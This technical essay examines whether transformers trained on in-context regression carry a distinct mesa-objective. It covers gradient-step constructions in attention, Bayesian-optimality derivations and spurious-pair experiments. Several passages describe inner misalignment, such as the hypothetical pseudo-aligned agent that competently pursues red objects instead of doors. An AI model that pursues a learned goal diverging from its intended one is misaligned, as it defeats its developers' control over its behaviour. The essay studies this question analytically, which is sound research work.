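# Does a Transformer's In-Context Least-Squares Objective Count as a Distinct Mesa-Objective?

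## In-context regression and the meaning of a mesa-objective

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to take up a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and one more English word, a language model can supply the French. To study how this works, researchers often use a much simpler case, in which the examples are pairs of numbers or vectors and the model has to predict the output for one last input. Small transformers (the neural-network architecture behind most language models) trained on such problems make nearly the same predictions as one would get by minimizing squared error over the examples in the prompt. Some of the researchers who found this called that inner loss a mesa-objective, a term from AI safety for a goal that a trained model may acquire and that may differ from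 the criterion used to train it. Despite the label, it is not obvious that a squared-error loss over a few example pairs can be a goal of that kind.

### One prompt and three estimators

Much of this setting comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which trained standard transformers from scratch on linear functions. The trained models predicted the outputs of linear functions not used in training about as accurately as the optimal least-squares estimator.

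An in-context regression prompt contains some *prompt examples* $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a *query* $x_q$, whose output $y_q$ the model must predict. Each prompt has its own newly drawn hidden weight vector, and each output is the inner product of that vector with the input, sometimes plus noise. Storing one vector in the model's parameters therefore doesn't help, because the model has to get each prompt's vector from the examples.

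Take inputs with a single coordinate, the two examples (1, 3) and (2, 5), and the query 3. No line through the origin fits both examples. *Least squares* picks the weights $w$ that minimize

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

If $X$ is the matrix with the inputs as rows and $y$ is the vector of outputs, the minimizer is $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$ whenever the inverse exists. In the example, the minimizer is 13/5 = 2.6, so the prediction for the query is 7.8.

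*Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large weights:

$$L_\lambda(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2+\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad w_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

With λ = 1, the weight shrinks to 13/6, or about 2.17, and the prediction to 6.5. The penalty is a *regularizer*, a part of the objective that disfavors some solutions regardless of the examples. It often improves predictions. For example, if the hidden vectors come from a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance σ², ridge regression with λ = σ² is the best possible predictor. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) uses this fact in its proofs.

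A *gradient step* only moves toward the least-squares solution. From starting weights $w_0$ it goes a distance set by the step size η in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$w_1=w_0-\eta\nabla L(w_0)=w_0-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_0^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Starting from zero, this leaves $w_1=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. With η = 0.1 the example gives 1.3, halfway to 2.6, and a prediction of 3.9.

In all three methods, the *in-context weights* $w$ are specific to one prompt, unlike the transformer's *trained weights* θ, which no prompt changes. Training adjusted θ to minimize the expected squared error on the query, $\mathbb{E}\,(\hat y_\theta-y_q)^2$, over prompts drawn from the training distribution.

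### Base objective and mesa-objective

The safety vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, because the search for a shape that keeps water in the bottle was run by its designer and not by the cap itself.

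Training is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that lower a loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the *base objective*. For the regression models above, the base objective is the expected squared prediction error over the training distribution. Training may produce a model that itself runs an optimization. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is used here as the opposite of *meta*), and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to select among candidates. Programmers write the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective results from training and is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance on the training data.

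A mesa-optimizer's objective can therefore differ from the base objective, and Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of closing this gap the inner alignment problem. A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that still goes to the door is robustly aligned. One that navigates competently to the red objects is pseudo-aligned, because its skill carried over but its objective was the wrong one. An agent that can no longer navigate competently has failed to generalize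 at all, which is no evidence of a second objective.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, which a system's behavior appears to optimize. Even a brick has a behavioral objective if trivial ones count, so matching predictions alone can't settle whether the regression models have a mesa-objective. Evidence about the weights is more useful. Until the question is settled, it is safer to use a neutral name, the *in-context objective*, for the function of the prompt's examples that the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) appears to minimize.

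### How one attention layer takes a gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives hand-constructed weights with which a single attention layer performs a step of gradient descent on a regression prompt. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, extends the construction to sequence prediction, which is closer to how developers train language models.

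In the simplest version of the second setting, each sequence consists of vectors $s_1,s_2,\dots$, and a hidden matrix turns each vector into the next, up to noise. Every sequence gets a fresh matrix. The transformer has to predict $s_{t+1}$ from everything up to $s_t$. The prompt examples are now neighboring pairs from the sequence itself, the in-context weights form a matrix Φ, and the in-context objective is

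$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2 .$$

An attention layer multiplies the token (the vector) at each position by learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key and a value. The query vector is unrelated to the regression query. At position $t$, the layer computes a score for every position up to and including $t$ by taking the dot product of the query vector at $t$ with that position's key. It then sums the values, weighted by these scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. *Linear self-attention* omits the softmax, so the layer's output is $\sum_{t'} v_{t'}\,(k_{t'}^\top q_t)$.

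The construction assumes that each token already contains a first guess $\Phi_0 s_t$, the current vector $s_t$ and the previous vector $s_{t-1}$.

1. The query vector at position $t$ is $s_t$ and the key at position $t'$ is $s_{t'-1}$, so the score is $s_{t'-1}^\top s_t$. It measures how far an earlier input lines up with the current one.
2. The value at position $t'$ is $\eta\,(s_{t'}-\Phi_0 s_{t'-1})$, the error of the starting weights on that example, scaled by the step size.
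3. Summing value times score gives $\eta\sum_{t'=2}^{t}(s_{t'}-\Phi_0 s_{t'-1})\,s_{t'-1}^\top s_t$. Apart from a shift of the index, this is $-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\,s_t$.
4. The layer adds its output to its input, so the first guess $\Phi_0 s_t$ becomes $(\Phi_0-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0))\,s_t$.

The last expression is the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step on $L_t$. The updated matrix never appears by itself, only in its product with $s_t$. The layer computes this prediction without evaluating $L_t$ or differentiating anything at run time, because the gradient of a squared error in a linear model is a sum of errors times inputs, and linear attention computes sums of products.

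Von Oswald and colleagues themselves use the safety term, describing Φ as learned by a gradient step on "the mesa-objective $L_t(\Phi)$" and citing Hubinger and colleagues for the terminology.

### What trained models do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer on prompts with ten examples, mostly with ten-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For comparison, they chose the hand-built layer's step size to minimize that layer's own loss over 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers gave nearly the same predictions and responded in nearly the same way to small changes in the query. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had not fitted the hand-built layer to the trained one.

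Two different algorithms could still agree that closely, so the researchers also compared the weights. Multiplying one of a linear layer's matrix products by a constant and dividing the other by it doesn't change what the layer computes. After correcting for this, they found that the trained weights approximately matched the construction, and that averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss. They also tested both layers on inputs from wider ranges than in training, and both got worse by the same amount.

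Least squares does not share that failure. If we double both inputs in the example above and keep the same underlying relation, the examples become (2, 6) and (4, 10). Least squares still returns 2.6, but one gradient step with η = 0.1 returns 5.2, because the step size suited the old inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) concludes that a single linear layer uses a different algorithm from ordinary least squares, though their predictions may resemble each other, since rescaling the inputs does not disturb least squares.

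The result was equally clean for one-layer sequence models. The trained layer's loss fell to that of a single gradient step with optimized step size and starting weights, and their error curves over context length coincided. Mahankali and colleagues then proved that, for regression prompts with standard normal inputs and hidden vectors, this match follows from the training loss, which equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's effective in-context weights and the ridge solution. One linear layer can't compute the matrix inverse that ridge regression needs, and one gradient step is the closest it can get to the ridge solution.

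The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear models with several layers generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. GD++, their variant of gradient descent, described these models well. Between steps, it also multiplies the inputs by $I-\gamma XX^\top$ (here with the inputs as columns), which makes the steepness of the loss more even across directions. For a model with five separate layers, the fit required ten extra tuned parameters. Predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the weights no longer matched in a simple way. Models with softmax attention also matched the construction, though less well.

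In the sequence experiments, 16 numbers could replace 3,200 in each attention head of a six-layer linear model, but von Oswald and colleagues found the compressed formula hard to interpret as an optimizer. They therefore used linear probes, simple decoders fitted to the network's activations. From layer to layer, the next vector became easier to decode, and so did $(SS^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}s_t$, the quantity a ridge solver needs, where $S$ has the earlier vectors as columns. The same held for full softmax transformers, whose first layer joins neighboring vectors into usable pairs. The error of a seven-layer model followed that of seven steps of their theoretical algorithm, again with settings chosen for low error rather than resemblance. These results are consistent with a layer-by-layer optimizer, but also with other iterative methods that gradually improve a prediction, and a probe can decode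 a quantity that the network never uses. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs, and ask for more work outside their controlled setting.

### What later work kept and revised

These results date from 2022 to 2024, and the one-layer case has held up. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proved for a simple class of sequences that training from a structured starting point converges to the construction, provided the first vector of each sequence satisfies a symmetry condition. Vectors with independent, mean-zero coordinates satisfy it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, still presents the linear-attention gradient step as a basic result, and *Context Collapse* (2026) builds on its multi-layer version.

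Plain gradient descent works less well as a general description. Zheng and colleagues also showed that when their condition doesn't hold, the trained layer generally does something else. Mahankali and colleagues and the concurrent *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) report that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimal single layer rescales the gradient with a matrix called a *preconditioner*. For deeper models, *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) cites 2024 work that found something closer to Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and converges far faster.

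The learned algorithm changes again with softmax attention. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a single softmax head learns a kernel regressor, which averages the examples' outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the query. Two or more heads together approximate a corrected gradient step. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the account to classification with cross-entropy loss. They found that a trained softmax layer takes a gradient step in a kernel's feature space, with a step size that depends on the context.

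Researchers disagree more sharply over whether these models run a general algorithm at all. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on in-context least squares failed once the distribution of prompts shifted, and interprets this as a sign of memorization. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise describes models that do well on data matching their training distribution but fail where classical estimators generalize exactly. The 2022 experiments found success under some shifts, so the result depends heavily on which shift is tested. Such failures rule out a complete least-squares solver, but they are weaker evidence against a gradient step with a fixed step size, which also fails under rescaling, as the doubled example shows. Getting worse on unfamiliar prompts also doesn't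 by itself show that a model has another objective, just as blundering about in the maze doesn't show that the agent has one.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built the optimizer into the model instead of relying on training to find it. Their layer minimizes a regularized squared error over the context to optimality at every position, and they trained language models of up to a billion parameters with it. People chose the form of this loss, whereas nobody wrote $L_t$ into the earlier transformers, so the MesaNet loss fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-objective poorly despite the name.

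Some critics deny that even those transformers optimize anything, because squared error is built into the layer's arithmetic and nobody can replace it with another loss. I will assume that they do optimize, since asking about their objective only makes sense if they do.

Training selects θ by squared error on outputs that the prompt does not contain, while the forward pass lowers squared error on outputs that it does contain. In the maze example, being a door and being red are separate properties that coincided during training. It is much less clear that the two squared errors are separate in this way, or that a loss whose data arrive with each prompt belongs to the model as a preference for red objects would. Is $L_t$ a distinct mesa-objective that could lead a competent model to behave in ways its training loss would not, or is it the base objective applied to the few examples in the prompt?

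## The argument that the in-context loss is only the training loss

Someone can accept that these transformers minimize a squared error over the prompt and still deny that they have an objective of their own. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training lowers squared prediction error, and so does the forward pass.
2. The forward pass takes its data from the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt decides which outputs the in-context weights must fit, so the model has no target of its own.
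3. Training favors whichever in-context procedure predicts the query best. If ridge regression with a particular penalty predicts best, training pushes the model toward ridge regression with that penalty.
4. The people who chose the training loss and the training data have therefore fixed every part of the in-context objective, and nothing remains that could be the model's own goal.

In the maze example, training rewarded reaching doors but did not determine whether the agent would seek doors or red things. According to this argument, regression has no such ambiguity.

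What the argument would show depends on the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes one as a model found by training that "itself optimizes an objective other than the training objective". Under this description, a model whose in-context loss is the training loss isn't a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues don't require the two objectives to differ, so under their definition the model could still be a mesa-optimizer, but a robustly aligned one. If the two losses are the same, there is no inner alignment problem under either definition.

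### The two losses side by side

Let L be the training loss and J the in-context objective:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(\text{prompt})-y_q)^2\big],\qquad J(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

Here $f_\theta(\text{prompt})$ is the transformer's prediction for the query. J is the ridge loss without its factors of ½, which don't affect where the minimum lies.

L scores the trained weights θ on outputs that the prompt doesn't contain, averaged over the training distribution, while J scores the in-context weights $w$ on the outputs in a single prompt.

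This remains true if the model is trained to predict every output in the sequence, as in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022). Each output is then first a query and later an example. It counts toward L at the position where the model can't see it yet, and toward J only at later positions.

So L and J are different functions, but the argument would still work if minimizing L fully determined J and always produced a model that predicts with J's minimizer.

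### Why the training data determine the penalty

This is exactly what happens in one important case. Suppose that each prompt has a hidden vector $w^*$ whose coordinates are independent and normal with mean zero and variance τ², and that the outputs are $y_i=w^{*\top}x_i$ plus normal noise of variance σ². The distribution of hidden vectors then serves as the *task prior*, which is the distribution over tasks, before any examples are given, that is implicit in a model's predictions. Let $D$ denote the prompt examples.

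The first step is to find the best prediction for one fixed prompt. For any guess $\hat y$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y_q)^2\mid D,x_q\big]=\big(\hat y-\mathbb{E}[y_q\mid D,x_q]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y_q\mid D,x_q).$$

The variance doesn't depend on the guess, so the best guess is the conditional mean. L is the average of this error over prompts, so a model minimizes L if it outputs the conditional mean on every prompt. Because the noise in the query's output averages to zero, the conditional mean is $m^\top x_q$, where $m=\mathbb{E}[w^*\mid D]$ is the *posterior mean*, the average hidden vector given the examples.

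The second step is to compute $m$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a candidate $w$ given the examples is proportional to its prior density times the density of the outputs under $w$:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;e^{-\|w\|^2/2\tau^2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}e^{-(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big]\Big).$$

The expression in square brackets is J with λ = σ²/τ². The most probable $w$ is therefore the one that minimizes J. Since J is quadratic, the posterior is a normal distribution, and a normal distribution has its peak at its mean. Hence

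$$m=\Big(X^\top X+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

which is the ridge solution. If both variances equal 1, the best penalty is λ = 1, the one used in the earlier ridge example.

This strongly supports the objection. Whoever generates the training data determines λ without writing it into the transformer, because they choose σ² and τ², and the ratio of these is the only value of λ that minimizes L. The preference for small weights, which appears nowhere in L, arises because the hidden vectors cluster around zero. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) shows that if they cluster around another vector β, the optimal predictor is a ridge solution that shrinks toward β.

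Akyürek and colleagues checked whether trained transformers follow the formula. They used eight-dimensional inputs, varied σ² and τ², and compared the models' predictions with those of ridge regression at different penalties. They focused on prompts with too few examples to determine the hidden vector, where the penalty has the most influence. For every combination of variances they tried, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the optimal penalty. On noise-free data, where the formula gives λ = 0, their 16-layer model nearly matched ordinary least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions agreed with those of the shortest one.

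On the same noise-free data, Akyürek and colleagues found that smaller models, with two to four layers, were closer to ridge regression with a positive penalty than to ordinary least squares, although the optimal penalty was zero. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Training therefore determines J completely only if the network is large enough to get near the minimum of L.

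The derivation also depends on the Gaussian prior. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) considers a mixture of two kinds of noiseless task, one of which has a hidden vector of half the dimension. The optimal predictor is then a blend of two least-squares solutions, weighted by how probable each kind of task is given the examples. Those weights depend on the outputs in the prompt, so ridge regression with a fixed λ can't reproduce the blend. The first step of the derivation still holds, because the posterior mean always minimizes L, but the second step, which turns the posterior mean into the minimizer of a simple loss like J, needs the Gaussian assumptions.

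### The same result outside regression

The first step is a special case of an older result about meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Like in-context learning, memory-based meta-learning adapts the model to a new task through its internal state while its trained weights stay fixed.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes models that assign probabilities to the next observation and train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the observation that occurred. A randomly chosen task generates each training sequence, and the model is not told which task it was. The expected loss therefore depends only on the distribution of sequences averaged over tasks, and the model minimizes it by matching that distribution. Conditioning on the observations so far gives the *posterior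 predictive*, which averages the predictions of all the tasks, with more weight on tasks under which those observations are more probable. Minimizing squared error would require predicting only the mean of the posterior predictive.

Ortega and colleagues' simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely at first. After two heads and one tail, the optimal prediction for the probability that the next toss is heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5. They trained a small recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward) on sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled a table of the possible counts of heads and tails.

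The coin predictor satisfies the same theorem as the regression models, yet it only needs to keep two counts and divide. It does not obviously minimize any loss as it reads the tosses. The theorem therefore establishes what a well-trained model predicts, but not whether the model computes that prediction by optimization.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. They trained recurrent networks on episodes of 20 steps and compared them with the exact Bayesian solutions. The networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from that of the Bayesian solutions on all 14 tasks.

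Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internals of the trained networks and the Bayesian solution, by learning a map from the states of one to the states of the other and checking whether the outputs still agreed. The Bayesian solution could simulate the networks well, but the reverse wasn't always true. They suspect that the networks keep distinctions that don't matter for the task. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state in the Bayesian predictor but may lead to different states in the network. Internal differences matter here because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, only a mesa-optimizer's internal workings determine its mesa-objective.

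All of these results assume that the network can represent the optimal solution and that training finds it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states the theorem with the same two conditions. Under these conditions, training can also set an agent's attitude to risk, which looks more like a trait of the agent than a regression penalty does. The Bayesian agents above are neutral toward risk because they care only about expected return, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changes to the meta-training procedure produce agents that are sensitive to risk and ambiguity.

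Von Oswald and colleagues make the related claim that the in-context algorithm in their sequence models amounts to "maximum a posteriori inference under the correct Bayesian prior and likelihood function". Maximum a posteriori inference means choosing the most probable weights given the data, which in the Gaussian case means minimizing J. If this claim were exactly right, their analysis would support the objection, since a correct prior matches the training distribution.

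However, it isn't exactly right for their experiments, where the hidden matrices are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A Gaussian prior would produce matrices that stretch some directions and shrink others. With orthogonal matrices, the most probable matrix generally differs from the posterior mean, which is what minimizes expected squared error. Regularized least squares therefore only approximates the optimal predictor, though it describes the trained models well.

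### Four senses of "the same objective"

The objection that the in-context loss is the training loss can mean at least four things: L and J are the same function, they have the same form, they lead to the same predictions on training prompts, or they lead to the same predictions on all prompts.

The in-context loss J and the training loss are different functions. Take the one-dimensional example with both variances equal to 1. After the first example, (1, 3), the minimum of J is 4.5, and the expected squared error of the best prediction for the query 3 is 5.5. After the second example, (2, 5), the minimum of J rises to about 5.8, while the expected error falls to 2.5. In general, an extra example can't lower the minimum of J, because it adds a nonnegative term. It also gives more information about the hidden vector, so it can't increase the expected error on a fixed query. *When Does Depth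 Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) expresses this expected error as the trace of the posterior covariance, which measures how uncertain the hidden vector remains, when the error is averaged over queries with equal variance in all directions and excludes the noise in the query's own output. The model can't reduce this uncertainty by fitting the examples more closely.

The objection starts from the resemblance between L and J, which both contain squared errors. J has a penalty that L lacks, but more importantly, the squared errors in J come from the normal noise, since the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, and not from the squared errors in L. Suppose that training used the absolute error on the query instead. The best prediction would then be the median of the posterior predictive, which equals the mean because the distribution is normal. The optimal model would still predict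 with the minimizer of the same J, even though L would no longer contain any squares. The resemblance between the two formulas is therefore weak evidence that one is a copy of the other.

The derivation does show that a model that minimizes L makes the same predictions as the minimizer of J with λ = σ²/τ² on prompts from the training distribution. This is enough to justify the claim that training rewards one particular in-context procedure, as long as "procedure" means a rule that assigns predictions to prompts.

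The predictions can still differ on some prompts. L is an average over the training distribution, so it doesn't constrain predictions on prompts outside that distribution, such as prompts with more examples than in training. With normally distributed inputs and noise, every prompt of the training length has positive probability density, so a continuous predictor that minimized L exactly would match the ridge solution on all of them. In practice, though, training only gets close to the minimum, and large errors on very rare prompts barely change the average, so the predictions can differ at this length too.

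Ortega and colleagues make the same point about inputs that never occurred in training, especially longer sequences, where accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that all of its models got worse beyond the training length. It calls this a signature of amortized inference, in which the model uses a fast approximation to Bayesian inference learned during training instead of doing the full calculation for each sequence.

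Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that an optimally trained single linear attention layer has nearly the same error as optimally tuned ridge regression if test prompts are about as long as training prompts, but can be suboptimal if the lengths differ a lot. The layer averages the products $x_iy_i$ over the prompt and multiplies the result by a trained matrix. In one dimension, with all variances equal to 1 and ten examples per training prompt, their formula for the optimal matrix gives 10/13. On a very long prompt, the average approaches the true hidden weight, so the layer's estimate approaches only about 77% of that weight, whereas ridge regression's estimate would approach all of it.

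The layer in this example does worse than ridge regression at both fitting the prompt examples and predicting the query, so it does badly on both J and L, like the agent that blunders about in the maze.

Still, agreement on training prompts can't rule out pseudo-alignment. The agent that goes to red objects also behaves perfectly in every training maze, and training produced its preference for red just as it produced λ. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a model's outputs no longer depend on the base objective, only on the algorithm it learned. So even though L determined J during training, minimizing J won't necessarily keep L low on new prompts. For example, a model that has σ²/τ² built in as its penalty would keep using that value on much noisier prompts, where a different penalty would give better predictions.

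## Which examples and which error measure the model fits

The second step of the argument was that whoever writes the prompt decides which outputs the in-context weights must fit. This is plausible for the regression prompts used in the theory, where each token contains both an input and its output. But most prompts are sequences of tokens with nothing to specify which are inputs and which are targets, or how heavily a large error should count compared with a small one. A model can't minimize a loss until all of this is specified.

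### How a network assembles its examples

When von Oswald and colleagues trained complete transformers, they supplied only one vector per token, and the first layer formed the pairs that the gradient-step construction needs. A linear probe on that layer's output at position 50 could recover the vector at position 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier vectors. The layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of what the vectors contained.

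The inputs to the linear model changed with the training data. In one variant, each token contained only 5 numbers computed from a hidden state with 15. Predicting the next observation then requires several consecutive observations (three, if there is no noise), and the first layer of these models carried forward the four preceding ones. In another variant, a random neural network transformed the state at every step. The early layers learned to encode the transformed state, so later layers could again fit a linear model.

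The in-context inputs were therefore single vectors, stacks of vectors or nonlinear features, depending on the training data. The later layers have a definite loss to lower only after the first layers have formed these inputs.

A defender of the argument can accept all of this. In the training sequences, each vector does produce the next, so consecutive vectors are the right pairs, and the people who chose the data also determined the pairing. A better test is a prompt in which a token's neighbor is not its target.

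### A prompt in which half the pairs are wrong

Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained models such prompts without further training. For each prompt, they drew a new orthogonal matrix $W$ and independent, standard normal inputs $x_i$, set $y_i=Wx_i$, and presented $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ as separate tokens. In this sequence, $x_1$ determines $y_1$, but $x_2$ is independent of $y_1$.

The models' error fell as the number of examples grew, so they could learn from a format that they had never seen in training. But they did worse than regression on the correct pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the first layer, which joins every token to the one before it. From $n$ examples it makes $n$ genuine pairs and $n-1$ spurious ones, in which an output serves as the input and the next, unrelated input serves as the target. The in-context objective becomes

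$$J_{\text{pairs}}(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y_i-\Phi x_i\|^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\|x_{i+1}-\Phi y_i\|^2 .$$

One spurious pair can greatly distort the prediction. Written as a row of tokens, the earlier examples (1, 3) and (2, 5) become 1, 3, 2, 5, which adds the pair (3, 2). This lowers the least-squares weight from 13/5 = 2.6 to 19/14, or about 1.36, and the prediction for the query 3 from 7.8 to about 4.1.

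More examples don't solve the problem. In von Oswald and colleagues' prompts, the spurious targets are unrelated to their inputs, so their products average to zero and contribute nothing to the estimate of $W$. But the spurious inputs roughly double the matrix that least squares inverts. With many examples, the fitted matrix therefore approaches $W/2$, each prediction approaches half the correct vector, and the squared error levels off at a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. Least squares on the genuine pairs alone would recover $W$ exactly after ten examples, since the vectors have ten coordinates and the outputs have no noise.

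As a control, von Oswald and colleagues ran least squares on the genuine and spurious pairs together. Its error curve resembled the transformer's, including a brief initial rise before the error began to fall. Researchers had already seen this rise, called *early ascent*, in large language models, and spurious pairs are one possible cause. The error probably rises because a ten-by-ten matrix can fit up to ten pairs exactly. With only a few examples, least squares fits the spurious pairs perfectly, which makes its predictions worse.

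The control also makes it unlikely that the models could not handle an unfamiliar prompt, because they did about as well as a standard algorithm does with the same wrong data.

The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy without changing the network. They placed an extra token between examples and tuned only that one vector, for 5,000 steps, to lower the regression error. A tuned prefix of 20 vectors at the start of the prompt seemed to help further with the first few examples.

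It isn't obvious why a separator works. If the network still paired every token with the one before it, each output would now have the separator as its target, and these pairs would shrink the fitted matrix about as much as the old pairs did. The tuned vector presumably changes how the network forms pairs or how much the later layers use them.

### A different objective or a misread prompt?

One answer is that the model has a different objective, because its trained weights add terms to the loss it lowers that the writer of the prompt never intended. "Pair each input with its output" and "pair each token with the next" gave the same pairs in every training sequence, much as doors and red things coincided in the training mazes. When the two rules gave different pairs, the model competently followed the second.

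The other answer is that the model treated the prompt as a sequence of the kind it had trained on, where one matrix produces every next vector. On this view, the model applied a false assumption about the data and had no new goal.

The half-sized matrix favors the second answer. The training loss scored the prediction of every next vector, so suppose we apply it to a long regression prompt, where it also scores the prediction of $x_{i+1}$ from $y_i$. If the model uses a single matrix $\Phi$ throughout, its expected error per example is, up to a factor of ½,

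$$\|W-\Phi\|^2+\|\Phi\|^2+d ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The first term comes from predicting the output, and the other two come from trying to predict the next input, which is unpredictable. The minimum is at $\Phi=W/2$, which is also what least squares on all the pairs converges to.

For a model limited to one matrix, $J_{\text{pairs}}$ and the training loss lead to the same solution. Both conflict with the experimenters' measure of success, which scores only the outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues stress that this measure differs from the training loss. A more flexible model could do better on both by using the alternation between inputs and outputs to predict $Wx_i$ after each input and zero after each output.

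The repair with the separator shows that a change to the prompt can correct the behavior, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a distinct mesa-objective. Painting the door red would also bring the red-seeking agent to the door, without changing the agent's objective.

The examples depend on the network as well as the prompt, since a network with a different first layer would extract different pairs from the same tokens. But this is only weak evidence for a goal that conflicts with training, because the unwanted pairs are exactly those that the training loss would score.

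### Layers with a built-in inner loss

The separation between tokens and examples is easier to see in layers whose designers wrote the inner loss down. Von Oswald and colleagues designed one, the *mesa-layer*, to replace an attention layer. At each position it solves

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2+\tfrac12\lambda\|\Phi\|^2$$

and outputs $\hat\Phi_t q_t$. The keys $k$, values $v$ and query vectors $q$ are learned linear functions of the tokens, as in ordinary attention, but now they have definite roles. Keys are the inputs of a regression problem, values are its targets, and the query vector is the test input. Training also sets the strength of the penalty.

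If the tokens already contain neighboring vectors, suitable matrices turn this loss into the ridge version of $L_t$. Other matrices define other regression problems on the same tokens. On the synthetic sequences, the strongest model the researchers tested had two layers, an ordinary softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer. They took this result as indirect support for their account of ordinary transformers, whose error approached that of the two-layer model as they added layers.

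In MesaNet, the version for language models, the inner loss differs from the training loss. The network trains on next-token cross-entropy, while each head fits learned values to learned keys by squared error. Learned forget factors determine how much each earlier key-value pair counts in that fit.

Von Oswald and colleagues report that these inner problems differ widely from head to head. They measured each problem's condition number, which compares the steepest direction of the loss with the flattest and indicates how hard the problem is to solve. It stayed fairly low in most heads, but in one or two per layer it was large and grew with the length of the text. These heads often had forget factors close to 1, so they hardly discounted older tokens.

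Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, went further from next-token prediction. The memory of their *test-time training* layer is itself a small model $f$ with weights $w$. For each token $x_t$, the layer takes a gradient step on

$$\ell(w;x_t)=\|f(\theta_K x_t;w)-\theta_V x_t\|^2 .$$

The input $\theta_K x_t$ and the target $\theta_V x_t$ come from the same token, so the layer learns to reconstruct one view of a token from another. The next token doesn't appear in the loss.

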